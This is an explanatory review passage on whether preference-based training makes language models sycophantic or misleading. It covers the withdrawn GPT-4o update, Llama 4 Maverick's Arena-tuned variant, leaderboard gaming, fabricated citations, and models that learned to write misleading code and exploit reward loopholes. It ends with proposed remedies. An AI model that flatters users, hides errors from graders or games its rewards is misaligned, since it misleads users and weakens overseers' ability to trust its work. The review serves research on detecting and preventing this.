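Two studies looked at specific habits that graders might encourage. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), as summarized by Wen and colleagues, found that a model trained on a reward model built from user upvotes wrote longer answers of lower quality. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and estimated how 23 features of an answer affected people's choices. Other things being equal, graders tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

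Two studies from late 2026 suggest that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, has a more complicated explanation than preference training, which researchers have often blamed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unwarranted agreement from agreement with users who are right. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable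 one. The reward for flattery in preference data therefore depends on who the graders are and what the developers ask them to judge.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. After learning from example answers but before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

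However, many of the example answers were written by larger AI models that had been through preference training themselves, so some of the flattery could have come indirectly from human preferences. Yang and colleagues also found that the chosen answers in all three models' preference data matched an internal signature of sycophancy more closely than the rejected ones did. Preferences can therefore push a model toward flattery even if most of the flattery comes from elsewhere. AI companies don't release the intermediate versions of their leading models, so outside researchers can't repeat the test on those models.

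*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. This is a clearer case of approval rising while honesty fell.

The evidence on invented citations is less clear. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used 900 questions to compare open models at several stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in the base models and 56.7% after the later stages. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the trained models but not in the base models. A preference model that used only the surface features of citations also favored the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mostly because they cited more. But fabrication didn't rise most where it should have if reward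 hacking were the cause, and the trained models may have just been better at following the instruction to cite. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible explanation but not proven.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days later.

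OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

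Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users.

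The thumbs ratings were part of the reward, and OpenAI also uses them in A/B tests, along with usage and side-by-side comparisons. A test based on the same kind of approval as the reward was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with that reward. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and didn't publish results from removing one change at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem.

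### Llama 4 Maverick and Chatbot Arena

Earlier that month, Meta had announced its Llama 4 models and reported a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which was not the version it released to the public. LMArena, which runs the site, said in a statement Willison quotes that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was customized "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), they show long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

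When LMArena tested the public version of Llama 4 Maverick, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a summary of *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* (Wiggers). Customizing a model can therefore improve its ranking considerably, but the rankings don't show which version was more accurate.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the site before the release. The paper argued that companies could raise their scores by testing many variants and publishing only the best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

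In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It estimated that picking the best of 50 variants adds only about 11 Elo points after 3,000 votes, or a win rate of about 52% against an equal model. New votes then remove this advantage.

That estimate covers the benefit of picking a variant that was lucky. A developer can also pick the variant that voters actually prefer, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers any such gain a substantial improvement in the model, and another of its statements calls helping developers optimize for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". This is reasonable if the goal is an enjoyable chatbot, but anyone who wants accurate work has to check whether the preferred variant also makes fewer mistakes.

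### Are experts harder to mislead?

Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability. The average passage would take about 15 minutes to read in full, but their evaluators had only three minutes. GDPval's graders have far more time.

Experts should approve fewer hidden errors. In the earlier example, that could turn declining accuracy into steady improvement. A control experiment by Wen and colleagues provides some support for this. They trained models on a reward for correctness itself, and those models became more accurate, while their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

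But experts' labels are sometimes wrong. The specialists in DeepFact missed many of the planted errors. Training on their verdicts would remove the errors they usually catch and could leave more of the subtle ones. The GPT-4o testers' doubts are encouraging, but those testers were experts in model behavior, and a strange tone is easier to notice than a wrong figure in a long document.

A direct test would train a model on expert comparisons of deliverables, then ask other experts to grade its flawed work from before and after training. If they approved a larger share of the flawed work after training, the model would have become better at getting errors past experts. Gao and colleagues saw little learning with fewer than 2,000 comparisons. At GDPval's pace, 2,000 comparisons would take more than 2,000 hours, about as long as OpenAI spends grading one model. A newer reward model might need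 fewer comparisons.

### When a preference test stops measuring quality

A preference test is a useful measure of quality if the work graders approve is usually good, but training on similar judgments can make this less likely. In the example with hidden errors, an approved answer is correct 75% of the time before training and 30% of the time after 20 rounds. Graders would also prefer the model after 20 rounds to the model after two, even though its accuracy has fallen from 79% to 32%.

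There is experimental evidence that training can raise scores on preference tests without a matching gain elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and tested it on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge:

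| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same. LMArena objects that an AI judge made the comparisons, so the result doesn't directly measure human votes. The Arena data may also have taught the model to handle difficult questions better, which a multiple-choice exam wouldn't necessarily show.

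*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that training with Skywork, a leading reward model, produced large gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where AI judges compare answers. The same training lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows specific instructions.

Something similar may have inflated GDPval scores, but this is only a conjecture. Better appearance alone is unlikely to explain the rise in scores, because models have also improved on work with checkable answers, such as Mercor's accounting tasks. OpenAI could test the conjecture by having experts check the winning deliverables of an older and a newer model for serious errors. If the newer model's winning deliverables contained at least as many serious errors as the older one's, its higher preference rate would be misleading.

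### Which remedies have worked?

The best-supported remedy is to reward correctness directly where a computer can check it, as Wen and colleagues did in their control experiment. But a weak check can miss errors too. Their programming model learned to write misleading code because its automatic reward used only two simple tests.

Reinforcement learning can also encourage cheating. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* treats this as suggestive evidence from one model family. Checkable rewards don't necessarily reduce flattery either. In the study by Yang and colleagues, OLMo 3 became 11.7 points more likely to agree with users' opinions during its final stage of training, which used such rewards. The increase for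 Tülu 3 was 1.5 points.

Work without a single right answer can still have parts that someone can check. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, training on checklists beat training on other automatic feedback on most benchmarks. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval, a preference test, would have chosen the Skywork reward model instead, because it did much better there even though it made instruction-following worse.

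AI critiques can help graders find errors, but the evidence comes mostly from grading rather than training. For instance, DeepFact's specialists became much more accurate when AI agents challenged existing labels. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such assistance hasn't tested it on the subtle, misleading errors that are likely to remain after training.

Separate rewards for correctness and style would at least stop a developer from accidentally trading one for the other. The closest evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, where correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. A model can still exploit other biases after one known bias is removed. An independent check of correctness would address more of them, but none of these studies compares models trained with and without such a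 check.

A different approach is to show graders what happens after someone uses an answer. *RLHS* (2025) simulates the consequences of an AI consultant's advice and shows them to evaluators before they judge the advice. In simulations of three consulting tasks and in experiments with people, training on these later judgments led to significantly better outcomes for users than training on immediate ones, and satisfaction stayed high. The method needs a realistic simulation, which is hard to build when consequences unfold over many steps. For some professional work, graders could observe real consequences instead. For instance, they could watch a new colleague try to make a booking with the concierge's reservation guide before judging it.
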